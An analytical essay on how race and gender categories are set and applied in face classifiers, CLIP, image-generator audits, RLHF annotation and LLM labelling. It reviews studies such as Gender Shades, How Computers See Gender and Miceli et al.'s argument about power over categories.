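Khan and Fu don't explain how they set chance agreement within a single group, so these values need careful interpretation. If all four classifiers call nearly every Korean face Asian, the standard formula counts almost all of that agreement as chance, which puts kappa close to zero. The published values fit a fixed chance level of 1/4. On that assumption, two classifiers picked at random agree on about 97% of the Korean faces but only 51% of the Balochi ones.

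The samples are small, with 27 to 49 faces each. Another 27 Balochi faces might easily give a value 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower, so the small difference between Filipino and Sardinian faces is not meaningful. The gap between Balochi and Korean faces is much too large to be due to chance, but it could partly come from the sources of the pictures. If most of the Icelanders were footballers facing a camera and most of the Balochi faces came from travel photographs, lighting and pose would differ along with ethnicity.

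Khan and Fu conclude that the categories encode stereotypes, and that people who don't match the stereotype fall outside them. The Gambian and Ethiopian results fit this well. Khan and Fu point out that most of the African diaspora in the United States comes from West and Central Africa, so datasets built from American pictures may contain few East Africans. But this explanation depends on which pictures the datasets contain, so it weakens their claim that conflicting rules are the main cause.

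### Later work on the same problem

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Khan and Fu's experiments, but researchers have since found similar patterns by other means. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), researchers collected a million web pictures per racial category by searching for related words and countries, then had three AI models label them. All three labels matched the search category for 33.5% of the "Black" pictures and 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. Some of that gap may come from the search, since a picture captioned "Mexico" may show a tourist. The researchers then built a balanced set of 25,000 pictures per category, using only pictures for which all three labels matched, so its "Latino" examples come from the small minority that every model labelled "Latino".

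Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, replaced the single ethnicity label with scores for how strongly a face belongs to each of four groups: African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian. Their pictures show faces in every group that could belong to another, and some that look mislabelled. Scores describe those faces better than one label, but they still cover only four groups. One of their balancing methods removed the people with the lowest scores for their own group, and they note that ethnic traits became more prominent as they removed more people. Models trained on data balanced by score had better fairness results than models trained on similarly sized datasets balanced by label. But the benchmark groups were presumably just as broad, so a person who fits none of the four might not have benefited.

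Other researchers merge the categories that people find hard to distinguish. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, reduced FairFace's seven races to Black, White and neither, and gave annotators a "Cannot Determine" option. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) had 19 people judge 300 artificial faces from six racial groups. It concluded that people could label Asian, Black and White faces reliably but not the rest, which it grouped as "Others". The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the race in the image generator's prompt, so the generator may have caused some of the failures. Merging categories makes the labels more consistent, but an average for the merged group can hide a large difference within it, as it did for FairFace's East and Southeast Asian faces.

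### Commercial gender classifiers

*How Computers See Gender* is the best-known test of what happens to people outside a two-category list. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker first examined ten commercial services. Eight classified gender, all with two options. Seven used male and female, while Clarifai used masculine and feminine and called its output "gender appearance", which makes clear that the label describes how someone looks.

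They then collected 2,450 public photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their posts: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They excluded blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, which made classification easier. On average, the gender classification services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft matched the hashtag for 98.3% of the #woman pictures and 97.6% of the #man pictures, but only 87.3% of #transwoman and 70.5% of #transman. For trans men, accuracy ranged from 61.7% with Amazon to 76.0% with Clarifai.

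Scheuerman and colleagues give an accuracy of 0% for the three non-binary hashtags. They didn't need to measure it, because a service that returns only male or female can't correctly classify someone who is neither. One agender person was photographed in a T-shirt with the words "not cis" (not cisgender), meaning that their gender differs from the one they were assigned at birth. Three of the services classified this person as male and Amazon's as female. Without a third output, training on more pictures of agender people wouldn't have made the classifications correct.

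Most of the people in the #man and #woman pictures were probably cisgender, and readers often treat the figures for those hashtags as accuracy for cisgender people. But the researchers point out that some trans men use #man. If the services misclassified these trans men more often than cisgender men, accuracy for cisgender men was slightly above 97.6%, and the real gap is a little wider than it appears.

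The hashtags record self-identification, whereas annotators who label faces for a classifier record observed gender. So a mismatch between a hashtag and a service's output doesn't by itself show that the service failed to reproduce its training labels, because annotators might also have labelled some of the same trans men as women. The researchers could have checked this by having annotators label the photographs too. The distinction may matter little to a man who has been misclassified, but a company trying to fix the problem would need to know whether the fault lay in the labels or in the model.

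### What these experiments can't separate

The zero for non-binary people follows from the list alone. The other results could have several causes. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the services had few trans people in their training data, but they couldn't inspect it. Annotators may also have labelled trans men in it as female. The list could also have contributed, if annotators had to choose one of the two genders even when they were unsure about a face.

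In Khan and Fu's experiments, all four classifiers had the same four output categories, so the list of categories can't explain why they disagreed with each other. It could explain why they all had trouble with Balochi faces, but the experiments included no classifier with a different list for comparison. The datasets differed in both their annotators and their pictures, so any disagreement could come from either.

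Each of these causes has some evidence. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022), in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived*, tested how the list of categories affects answers by randomly giving people of Middle Eastern or North African descent one of two versions of a census question. When the question had no category for their group, 80% of one sample identified as White. When it included one, 88% chose it, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. People could tick more than one box. The version without the category also named Lebanese and Egyptian as examples of White, so those examples may explain part of the effect. The participants were also describing themselves, and an annotator looking at a stranger's face might respond less strongly to a new category.

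The evidence on annotators' habits is mixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that annotators used the label "happy" at different rates for men and women whose facial muscles had moved in similar ways, but found no systematic difference between racial groups. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) compared labels from workers in different demographic groups and found no systematic difference. The two findings are compatible, because comparing groups of annotators can't reveal a habit that all the groups share.

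The choice of pictures also affects the result. Krishnan and colleagues found that an unbalanced training set widened the gaps between groups in gender classification accuracy. Gaps remained even when the networks were trained on FairFace, a balanced dataset. All five networks were then least accurate for Black women, at 74.9% on average.

### An experiment that could separate them

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. The versions used the same tweets and definitions but differed in the number of screens and the order of the questions. When both questions were on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. They marked 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for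 offensive language.

Kern and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using every individual label instead of a majority vote. The models' predictions differed too, but less than the labels had. On hate speech, agreement between the most common labels from any two versions ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale similar to kappa, while agreement between the models' predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement in the labels was probably random variation among three annotators, which a model averages out over thousands of examples. Researchers therefore have to train and compare models to find out how much a difference in labels changes the predictions.

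The same approach would work for race labels if researchers varied the list, the annotators and the pictures independently. They could collect two sets of 10,000 photographs, one mainly of celebrities and the other drawn evenly from many countries, and ask the people in them how they identify. Annotators from three countries would label both sets. Within each country, researchers would randomly give each annotator one of three lists: the one from Sofia, FairFace's, or a longer one that allows several answers and "none of these". They would train the same network separately on each of the 18 combinations of pictures, annotators and list, then test the 18 trained networks on a separate set of faces from people who had also said how they identify.

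To measure the effect of the list, researchers would compare classifiers trained with different lists but the same pictures and annotators from the same country. They could count how many people who identify as Middle Eastern are classified as White or Caucasian under each list. Similar comparisons would measure the effects of the annotators and the pictures. Researchers could also see whether the causes interact, such as whether the annotators' country matters only when a list has no suitable category. Since every individual label would be available, they could repeat the training with majority votes without paying for new judgements.

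The experiment would need 540,000 judgements for the training pictures, with three per face in each condition. That is less than twice the minimum for FairFace. LAOFIW, with about 10,000 faces, was large enough to train a reasonably accurate classifier. It would be harder to find 20,000 people willing to supply a photograph and describe their own race.

Researchers might use language models as annotators to save money, but *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that the models' labels depend on how the task is designed. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs, and median agreement was 0.91 when the design stayed the same but 0.76 when it changed. A model's consistent answers may therefore result from how the question was asked.

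## What becomes of the categories in models trained on web data and human ratings?

Unlike the face classifiers, many newer models have no fixed list of outputs. A chatbot can write any word and an image generator can draw any face, so no requester decides in advance which races they can name or show. But someone who uses such a model to sort people by race or gender, or who counts the people in its pictures that way, needs a set of categories. That person often had nothing to do with the training data.

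### Labels written after training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an early model of this kind. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a series of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training brought the numbers for each picture closer to those for its own caption and moved them away from those for other captions.

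To classify a face, a developer writes labels such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the developer supplies no training pictures for the labels. A softmax step turns the similarities into probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier.

CLIP again uses a list of categories, but the developer writes it after training and can change it in seconds. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's own study of the model's risks, says that any developer can define a category "and the model will provide some result". How CLIP interprets the words in a label depends on the people who wrote the captions it was trained on. OpenAI also had some influence because it chose the search terms used to collect the pictures. Many of those terms came from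 English Wikipedia.

Radford and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels affects CLIP's classifications. They had CLIP give each of 10,000 FairFace pictures one of 21 labels. Fourteen combined FairFace's seven races with two genders, three concerned crime, such as "thief", and four were non-human, such as "animal". CLIP put 14.4% of Black faces in a non-human category, nearly twice the share for any other race. It put 35.0% of children aged three to nine in either a crime-related or a non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", that figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

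The model and the pictures stayed the same, so the list must have caused the change. The experiments on race classifiers had no such comparison. This comparison concerns age, though, and adding a race to a list might not have as large an effect.

The softmax step also shows what the new label did. If label $i$ has similarity $s_i$ to the picture and probability $p_i$, and $a$ is a positive number fixed during training, then for any two labels

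$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{a(s_i - s_j)}$$

so adding a third label can't change which of the two is ahead. If CLIP matched a boy's face more closely with "thief" than with any race and gender, it still did so afterwards, and "child" merely scored higher than both. The association was still in the model, and the next developer to leave "child" off the list would find it again.

### What captions teach a model about race

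Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP's answers with FairFace's race labels. They said they used FairFace's categories to allow comparison with earlier work, not to endorse them. CLIP's zero-shot answers matched the labels for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of the others. The second figure probably counts any answer except White as a match, since the paper groups the other six races as "Non-White".

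A simple classifier trained on CLIP's picture features with FairFace's labels was 93.4% accurate on White faces. CLIP's features could therefore separate White faces much as FairFace's annotators had. The zero-shot version did badly because the meaning of "White" that CLIP had learned from captions didn't cover the same faces.

In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) gradually blended the faces of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into the faces of people who identified as White, and tested how CLIP labelled the resulting images. At the halfway point, CLIP labelled 69.7% of the Black-White women "Black" rather than "White". It labelled 75.8% of the Latina-White women "Latina" and 89.1% of the Asian-White women "Asian". The researchers connect this to hypodescent, the American "one-drop rule" that assigned people of mixed ancestry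 to the group with lower status.

The results for men fit that explanation less well. CLIP assigned "Black" to only 53.8% of the Black-White men, and showed no such tendency for Asian-White or Latino-White men. In earlier psychology studies, people showed stronger hypodescent when judging male faces than female ones, so CLIP doesn't simply reproduce the human pattern.

Another finding may explain more. As a Black man's face turned into a White man's, its similarity to the label "White" barely changed and stayed close to its similarity to "person", while its similarity to "Black" changed with the blend. People who write captions probably mention race mainly when the person isn't White. If so, CLIP had little chance to learn which faces "White" describes, and a face with some features of another group would easily match that group's label better. Millions of caption writers would then have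 set this rule without meaning to, and no requester chose it.

OpenAI didn't publish CLIP's training pictures, so nobody outside the company can check this directly. LAION-400M is a public collection of a similar size, and researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* compares the collection's captions with those models. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", the researchers calculated the share that showed women among pictures that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women. They also measured whether CLIP associated the word more closely with pictures of women or of men. The share of pictures showing women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. It explained about 64% of the variation in how often two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image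 generator, drew a woman when given the word.

These are correlations, but the models learned from these captions or very similar ones, so it is reasonable to think that the captions caused much of the pattern. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. People whom the study's classifier labelled Middle Eastern did appear with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected, but it is still unknown whether CLIP learned that association in proportion.

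The language of the captions also affects a model's biases. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and found that their biases depended partly on the language's grammatical gender and on how much training material was available in it.

Whoever tests a model chooses the labels and also the threshold between them, which can determine whether a person is classified as male or female. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, gave CLIP 11,299 pictures and two labels, male and female. It classified 95.54% of the full faces correctly. When the pictures showed only the area around the eyes, it labelled far too many people male, until the researchers moved the threshold and accuracy reached 85.29%.

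### Old label sets as measuring instruments

An image generator produces faces without race or gender labels, so an auditor checking whether it draws mostly White men has to label the faces and count them. Paying people to label tens of thousands of faces is slow and expensive. Many auditors therefore use a classifier trained on an older face dataset, which limits their counts to the categories that classifier uses.

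For the audit *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, researchers generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models and classified them with FairFace's model. Young Black women made up an estimated 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. FairFace's model is fairly reliable for Black faces and for gender, so classification errors are unlikely to explain a shortfall that large.

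The audit provides much less information about other groups. FairFace's model did considerably worse on real portraits of Latino and Indian people, which was another reason the researchers put them in "Others" with Middle Eastern people. Those three groups make up a very large part of the world's population, which the researchers were comparing the generators with. A generator that drew many Latinos and no Indians could get the same score as one that did the opposite.

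The researchers describe their four races as a "measurement device" and do not claim that these are natural human categories. They also write of "male-coded" faces instead of men. Both descriptions are apt because a generated face belongs to nobody, so a label can only record how the face looks to others and cannot contradict anyone's self-identification. That removes one objection to labelling race from a picture, but it doesn't settle whose impressions FairFace's model reproduces.

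Researchers also use the classifier to test methods for making image generators fairer. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) relies on FairFace's model for all its race and gender figures. To check the model, the researchers asked two generators for groups of people of one specified race and gender, and treated the requested categories as the correct labels. FairFace's model matched the requested race about 95% of the time. This shows that the generators and the classifier associate similar appearances with a label such as "Asian woman", which they would also do if they had learned the same stereotype.

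The auditors dropped FairFace's Middle Eastern and Latino categories because earlier studies reported that classifiers confuse them with other categories. When FairFace's model assigned either category, the auditors counted it as an abstention. A generator adjusted to balance the four remaining races could therefore get a perfect score without ever generating a recognisably Middle Eastern person.

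Gender counts can also leave out some images. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) examines several detectors that auditors use, including FairFace's model and CLIP with one male and one female label. One CLIP-based method discards any picture whose score for the chosen gender is below 90%. If androgynous faces tend to get low scores, this method will give similar results for a generator that draws many of them and one that draws none.

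In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) object to fixed racial categories in machine learning generally. They argue that the usual lists are centred on the United States, suit Europe badly and erase people of mixed race. They recommend that researchers drop race as a categorical variable and instead measure the traits that lead to discrimination in a given setting, such as skin tone, language or nationality. Auditors of image generators can use only part of this advice, because a generated portrait has a skin tone but no nationality.

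Nuria Oliver co-wrote both this critique and *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, which cites it but still uses four racial categories. The two papers don't really conflict, because showing that image generators hardly ever produce pictures of young Black women requires a count of Black women, and FairFace's model makes that count easy to get. But because the model is so easy to use, each new audit also gives the next auditor another reason to use the same categories.

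### Who rates the chatbots?

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, and many then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank answers to a prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the chatbot so it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

Annotators who rate a chatbot's answers judge which answer is more helpful, or whether an answer is harmful. The answers may include remarks about race and gender, but the annotators don't assign anyone a race or gender. Their work resembles face labelling in how developers choose and instruct annotators, but that resemblance doesn't show that ratings determine which racial categories a chatbot uses.

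OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of roughly 40 contractors, whom it screened for agreement with its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the screening. The researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own and graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. Candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time normally failed. Candidates also assessed their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups.

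OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they had written the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The chat room resembles the arrangement in Buenos Aires, where hard cases went to the client. The screening goes further, because it removes people who disagree before they label anything. How much the screening changed InstructGPT's answers is unknown. To find out, someone would have to train another version on ratings from the rejected candidates.

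### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three purposes that annotators' judgements can serve. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have good reason to overrule the annotator. Under the evidence model, an annotator's judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, annotators have some right to decide because they represent the public, so the designers should accept their decision even if they disagree.

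Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". A legislature can set a tax rate without knowing better than anyone else what the correct rate is. Its authority differs from the epistemic authority that annotators in Sofia seem to have granted their client.

The models matter in practice because they call for different procedures, which Coyne sets out roughly as follows.

| Purpose of the ratings | Whom to hire | How to check the work | What to do about disagreement |
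|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Compare it with the designers' answers | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | Usually take the majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement as the test | Keep the proportions |
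| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't use agreement as the test | Do whatever is fair to those affected |

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. As an example of evidence, Coyne cites Anthropic researchers who in 2022 let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. The researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgement less independent. One example of authority is jury learning, where the developer picks the mix of annotators.

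Coyne writes about chatbots, but the distinction also helps with labelling photographs. A label for observed race is evidence of how a community sees someone. By Coyne's reasoning, a developer who wants to record that should hire a representative sample of the community and keep the proportions of their answers. Dataset makers who hire whoever is available and take a majority vote are measuring a community's perceptions with a method meant for establishing facts or extending their own judgement.

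Mixing the models can defeat the purpose of the annotation. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive, it shouldn't remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff. Vague instructions are also a problem. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this didn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne worries most that a company will advertise its annotators as experts or representatives of the public while keeping control itself. The annotators would then seem partly to blame for a harmful answer. Under the extension model, the developer is at least clearly responsible.

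One objection to the authority model is that annotators answer to the developer, who sets up the process and can end it. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with power over them, as governments do with independent agencies. They can, but laws usually make it difficult for a government to ignore its own agency, whereas a developer who dislikes the annotators' decisions can normally hire others and train again. Both of Coyne's examples of authority are methods from research papers, and neither shows a company accepting a result it opposed.

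Outsiders can't easily tell which approach today's companies follow. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers all aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but often left it unclear who had chosen these goals. They gave few details of how they selected and trained annotators, and disclosed particularly little about human feedback in the recent documents.

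Language models have also replaced some of the annotators. In a method called constitutional AI, a model ranks the answers according to written principles. Coyne notes that such principles are specific enough to contain some of the designers' preferences, whereas a bare instruction to avoid harm contains hardly any. Developers who use such principles have less need to find annotators who think alike.

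### A prompt in place of instructions

Language models now assign race and gender labels as well. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, three models labelled web pictures using seven race categories taken from FairFace and two similar datasets. The researchers admitted that the list mixes race with ethnicity inconsistently, but kept it to match earlier work. The gender options were female, male, mixed (the picture showed people of different genders) and unclear (it showed no person or gave no sign of gender). As in the task where "other" meant that a box contained no face, no option described someone who is neither male nor female.

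The researchers trained a classifier mainly on labels that all three models agreed on, then used it to label almost 200 million images of people. Two human annotators checked 648 of the pictures. For race, the classifier's agreement with them averaged 0.638 on a scale similar to Fleiss' kappa, almost as high as their agreement with each other, which was 0.654. The classifier and the annotators also tended to confuse the same groups, such as White, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Because they all used the same list of categories, the comparison supports using the classifier to imitate human annotators but does not test the categories themselves.

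Other researchers have language models guess race from names, which reveal even less than faces. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) includes a prompt for classifying academic authors as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Middle Eastern, South Asian or Unknown. An Indian name fits both "Asian" and "South Asian". A reworded version replaces "Asian" with "East Asian", which removes that overlap but leaves no good category for a Vietnamese name. Neither list has a category for Native Americans, though the researchers compared the two wordings on 200 voters in North Carolina, which has one of the largest Native American populations in the eastern United States.

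Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask who sets the standards for AI inferences about people and what justifies their authority. For these labels, whoever writes the prompt chooses the list of categories, and the model's training determines how it applies them to a particular name. The prompt writer has even more control than the client in Sofia, because nobody like Ali or Eva works between the prompt writer and the model.

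A model that answers "Asian" when told to reply with only a category name is not deferring to the requester, and its answer provides no evidence about why human annotators accept a requester's categories. The instruction also prevents the model from reporting that two categories overlap, which a human annotator could have mentioned to a team leader.

Testing a list of categories is much cheaper with prompts than with human annotators. To compare four lists, a requester has to pay annotators for every judgement four times. A researcher with a language model can run the same names through all four lists in an afternoon and count how many people change category. *Who Gets Counted?* compares four versions of its race prompt. No dataset maker in the 92-database audit is known to have made such a comparison with its annotators.

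## Is the problem bias in the data or power over the categories?

Comparing four race prompts shows how many people change category, but someone still has to choose a prompt. Most researchers who study unfair machine learning take the list of categories as given, find the groups that a model handles badly, and call the difference bias. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that researchers should also study who has the power to set the categories. Their article is a commentary that relies partly on their own fieldwork with annotators, so it adds little independent evidence to what that fieldwork found.

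### The argument

Miceli and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but their case has roughly four steps:

1. A label about a person doesn't measure one fixed truth.
2. Annotators work to instructions, so their personal opinions aren't the main influence on the labels.
3. Anyone who removes bias from a dataset needs a definition of a correct label, and usually takes the requester's.
4. Researchers should therefore examine who sets that definition, and why.

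One definition describes data bias as "a systematic distortion in the data", which a researcher can measure by comparing the data with a reference sample. That works for some questions. If 70% of the people in a dataset of Londoners are men, a population count will show that men are overrepresented. But a researcher who suspects that annotators used the label "Latino" in a distorted way can often compare those labels only with ones that other annotators chose from a different list.

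Miceli and colleagues mainly criticise research on "worker bias", and single out a 2019 paper by Hube and colleagues that proposed a way to stop crowdworkers' strong opinions from affecting labels. They object that such research treats annotators as the source of the error, although annotators are at the bottom of a hierarchy and can lose their income if they ignore the instructions. If one of the refugees in Sofia had labelled a face Kurdish, the client would have counted that as a mistake, and a method for removing worker bias would have helped remove the label.

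Miceli and colleagues want researchers who study bias and those who study power to work together, although their subtitle, "Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?", sounds like a call to drop one subject for the other. They say that trying to build less biased systems is "not bad" and sometimes reduces harm. Their premises support this modest conclusion. To show that power matters more than bias, they would have to compare how much harm each causes, which they don't attempt.

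### Studying up

The phrase "studying up" comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, whose essay "Up the Anthropologist" appeared in the 1972 collection *Reinventing Anthropology*. Anthropologists had paid little attention to elites, and Nader called on them to study people with power. An anthropologist interested in debt, for instance, might study the bank as well as its poorest customers. Nader later linked the collection to the political movements of the time, including the civil rights, feminist, consumer and anti-war movements.

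Barabas, Doyle, Rubinovitz and Dinakar brought the idea into research on algorithms with *Studying up* (2020). They examined pretrial risk assessment in the United States, where courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Debate had largely been about whether such tools were fair to defendants. Barabas and colleagues focused instead on the people with authority in the court system.

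For labelled data, studying up means studying requesters. Miceli and colleagues want researchers to find out who requesters are, what they need, and which pressures inside their organisations lead them to order data in a particular way. Their own fieldwork did this only in part. For the Sofia study, they interviewed annotators, managers and the staff of a company in Berlin, but apparently nobody from the client that wrote the list of seven ethnicities. The annotators followed that list, and why the client chose it is still unknown.

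### Facebook's real-name policy

In 2015 Facebook required people to use their real names. Its software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. Names with several words or unusual capitalization were at risk, so the software seemed to treat English-style names as the standard.

An engineer would probably look at the training data first. If it contained few Indigenous names, adding several thousand would teach the software that a surname can have three words, and most of these people would have kept their accounts. Miceli and colleagues agree that this approach "is not wrong". (If programmers had written the rule by hand, there would have been no training data to fix, but they could have relaxed the rule.)

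However, whoever labels the new names as real needs a definition of a real name. If Facebook goes by official documents, and a woman's friends have called her by a different name for twenty years, that name counts as fake and a perfect classifier would always reject it. Facebook would have to change the definition to accept her name, because the software already applies it correctly and more data wouldn't change the result.

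Miceli and colleagues also ask whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all. If the aim was to stop impersonation, Facebook could have looked for it directly, without deciding which names are real. Someone whose job was to improve the name classifier would have had no reason to suggest that. But asking who decides doesn't tell us what the definition should be, and a committee of users could also adopt one that shuts people out.

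### Gender Shades

The best-known study of bias in face classifiers, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), is a harder case. It tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces contained few women with dark skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and range of skin colours.

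Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and counted its three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The annotators based the gender labels on the person's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. The table gives the percentage of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

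| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines the error rate as a share of the classifier's answers, but the numbers fit a share of the people. Darker women were 21.3% of the sample, and 34.7% of them is about 61% of IBM's errors, which matches the lowest share that the paper reports.)

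Judged by the last column alone, all three products might seem ready to sell. Miceli and colleagues write that darker-skinned women were up to 44 times more likely to be misclassified than lighter-skinned men. That figure seems to come from dividing IBM's error rate for the women by Face++'s for the men. IBM's own ratio is about 116, but it depends on a single lighter-skinned man whom IBM's product misclassified, so the gap of 34 percentage points is more informative.

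The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and made no other mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru also warn that skin colour itself may not be the cause. Darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. If the classifiers had learned that women have long hair, for example, the errors would be partly due to what they had learned to treat as a woman.

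### What better accuracy leaves open

The obvious remedy is to train the classifiers on more pictures of women with dark skin. Miceli and colleagues ask where those pictures would come from, under what conditions, and who would classify them. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that attempts to balance datasets have already raised questions about unethical data collection. It also takes up the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's question of what it means for people to become "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society.

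Surveillance is the most serious of these worries. Police forces have long watched and mistreated Black people, so Miceli and colleagues ask whether software that recognises dark-skinned faces better would make this worse. But *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies faces by gender, which can't identify anyone. The worry applies to face recognition, and to gender classifiers only if companies use the same new pictures to improve both. Poor accuracy doesn't protect people from the police, because a mistaken match could lead to a false accusation, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out.

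In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, offers a thought experiment that helps to separate these questions from bias. It concerns a tool for predicting reoffending that had nearly twice the rate of false alarms for Black defendants as for White ones. If the rates had been equal, people could still object to a court that jails someone for a crime they might commit. Similarly, if all three gender classifiers had an error rate of 1% for each of the four groups, they would still have no correct answer for a non-binary person, and a shopper might still object to a camera that records their gender.

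Buolamwini and Gebru raised several of these points themselves in *Gender Shades*. They called the two-gender labels "reductionist", complained that the companies didn't say whether their products classified gender identity or biological sex, and reported that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans. They also wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, which their study left out. Some people who cite the paper read it more narrowly, as if more data would solve the problem.

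### Do the premises hold?

Miceli and colleagues write that data "never represents an absolute truth" and "always remains biased". If every dataset is biased, calling one biased is no reason to prefer another. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) offers a more useful definition, in which a bias is a departure from some standard of symmetry, and not every departure is bad. If most prisoners in a country are men, an accurate dataset of its prisoners should contain mostly men. Under this definition, anyone who complains about a bias has to name the standard they are using, and others can ask why they chose it.

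Researchers can also check some labels against what people say about themselves, as *How Computers See Gender* did with Instagram hashtags. Miceli and colleagues could reply that using self-identification as the standard is itself a decision about whose word counts. That is true, but once researchers have chosen the standard, the error rate is a matter of fact. A classifier that labels a woman member of parliament as a man, contradicting her name, her title and her own account of herself, is wrong by every standard in this dispute.

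The claim that annotators work to instructions also needs qualifying, because their backgrounds change the labels on some faces. Miceli and colleagues don't really deny this. They say that "several" problems blamed on workers come from inequalities of power, and they want researchers to treat workers' dissent as an asset, which assumes that workers have judgement of their own. It is more accurate to say that requesters decide whether annotators' judgement counts.

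Bias research also doesn't always accept the requester's definition. An audit that scores a product on the product's own categories accepts it, as *Gender Shades* had to. *How Computers See Gender* also measured accuracy, but its researchers used labels that the companies hadn't chosen. This allowed them to find 0% accuracy for non-binary people, which exposed a fault in the list of categories itself.

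### Companies that withdrew gender labels

Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service in 2020 and replaced them with labels such as "person". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes a spokesperson as saying that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the change followed Google's principle of avoiding unfair bias. Google therefore cited bias to justify dropping a category, a change that critics of its power over categories might have wanted. The change probably had little effect on Google's business, because the company did not sell a separate gender classification service. Scheuerman, the first author of *How Computers See Gender*, welcomed the decision but told VentureBeat that Google seemed to be trying to set itself apart from competitors.

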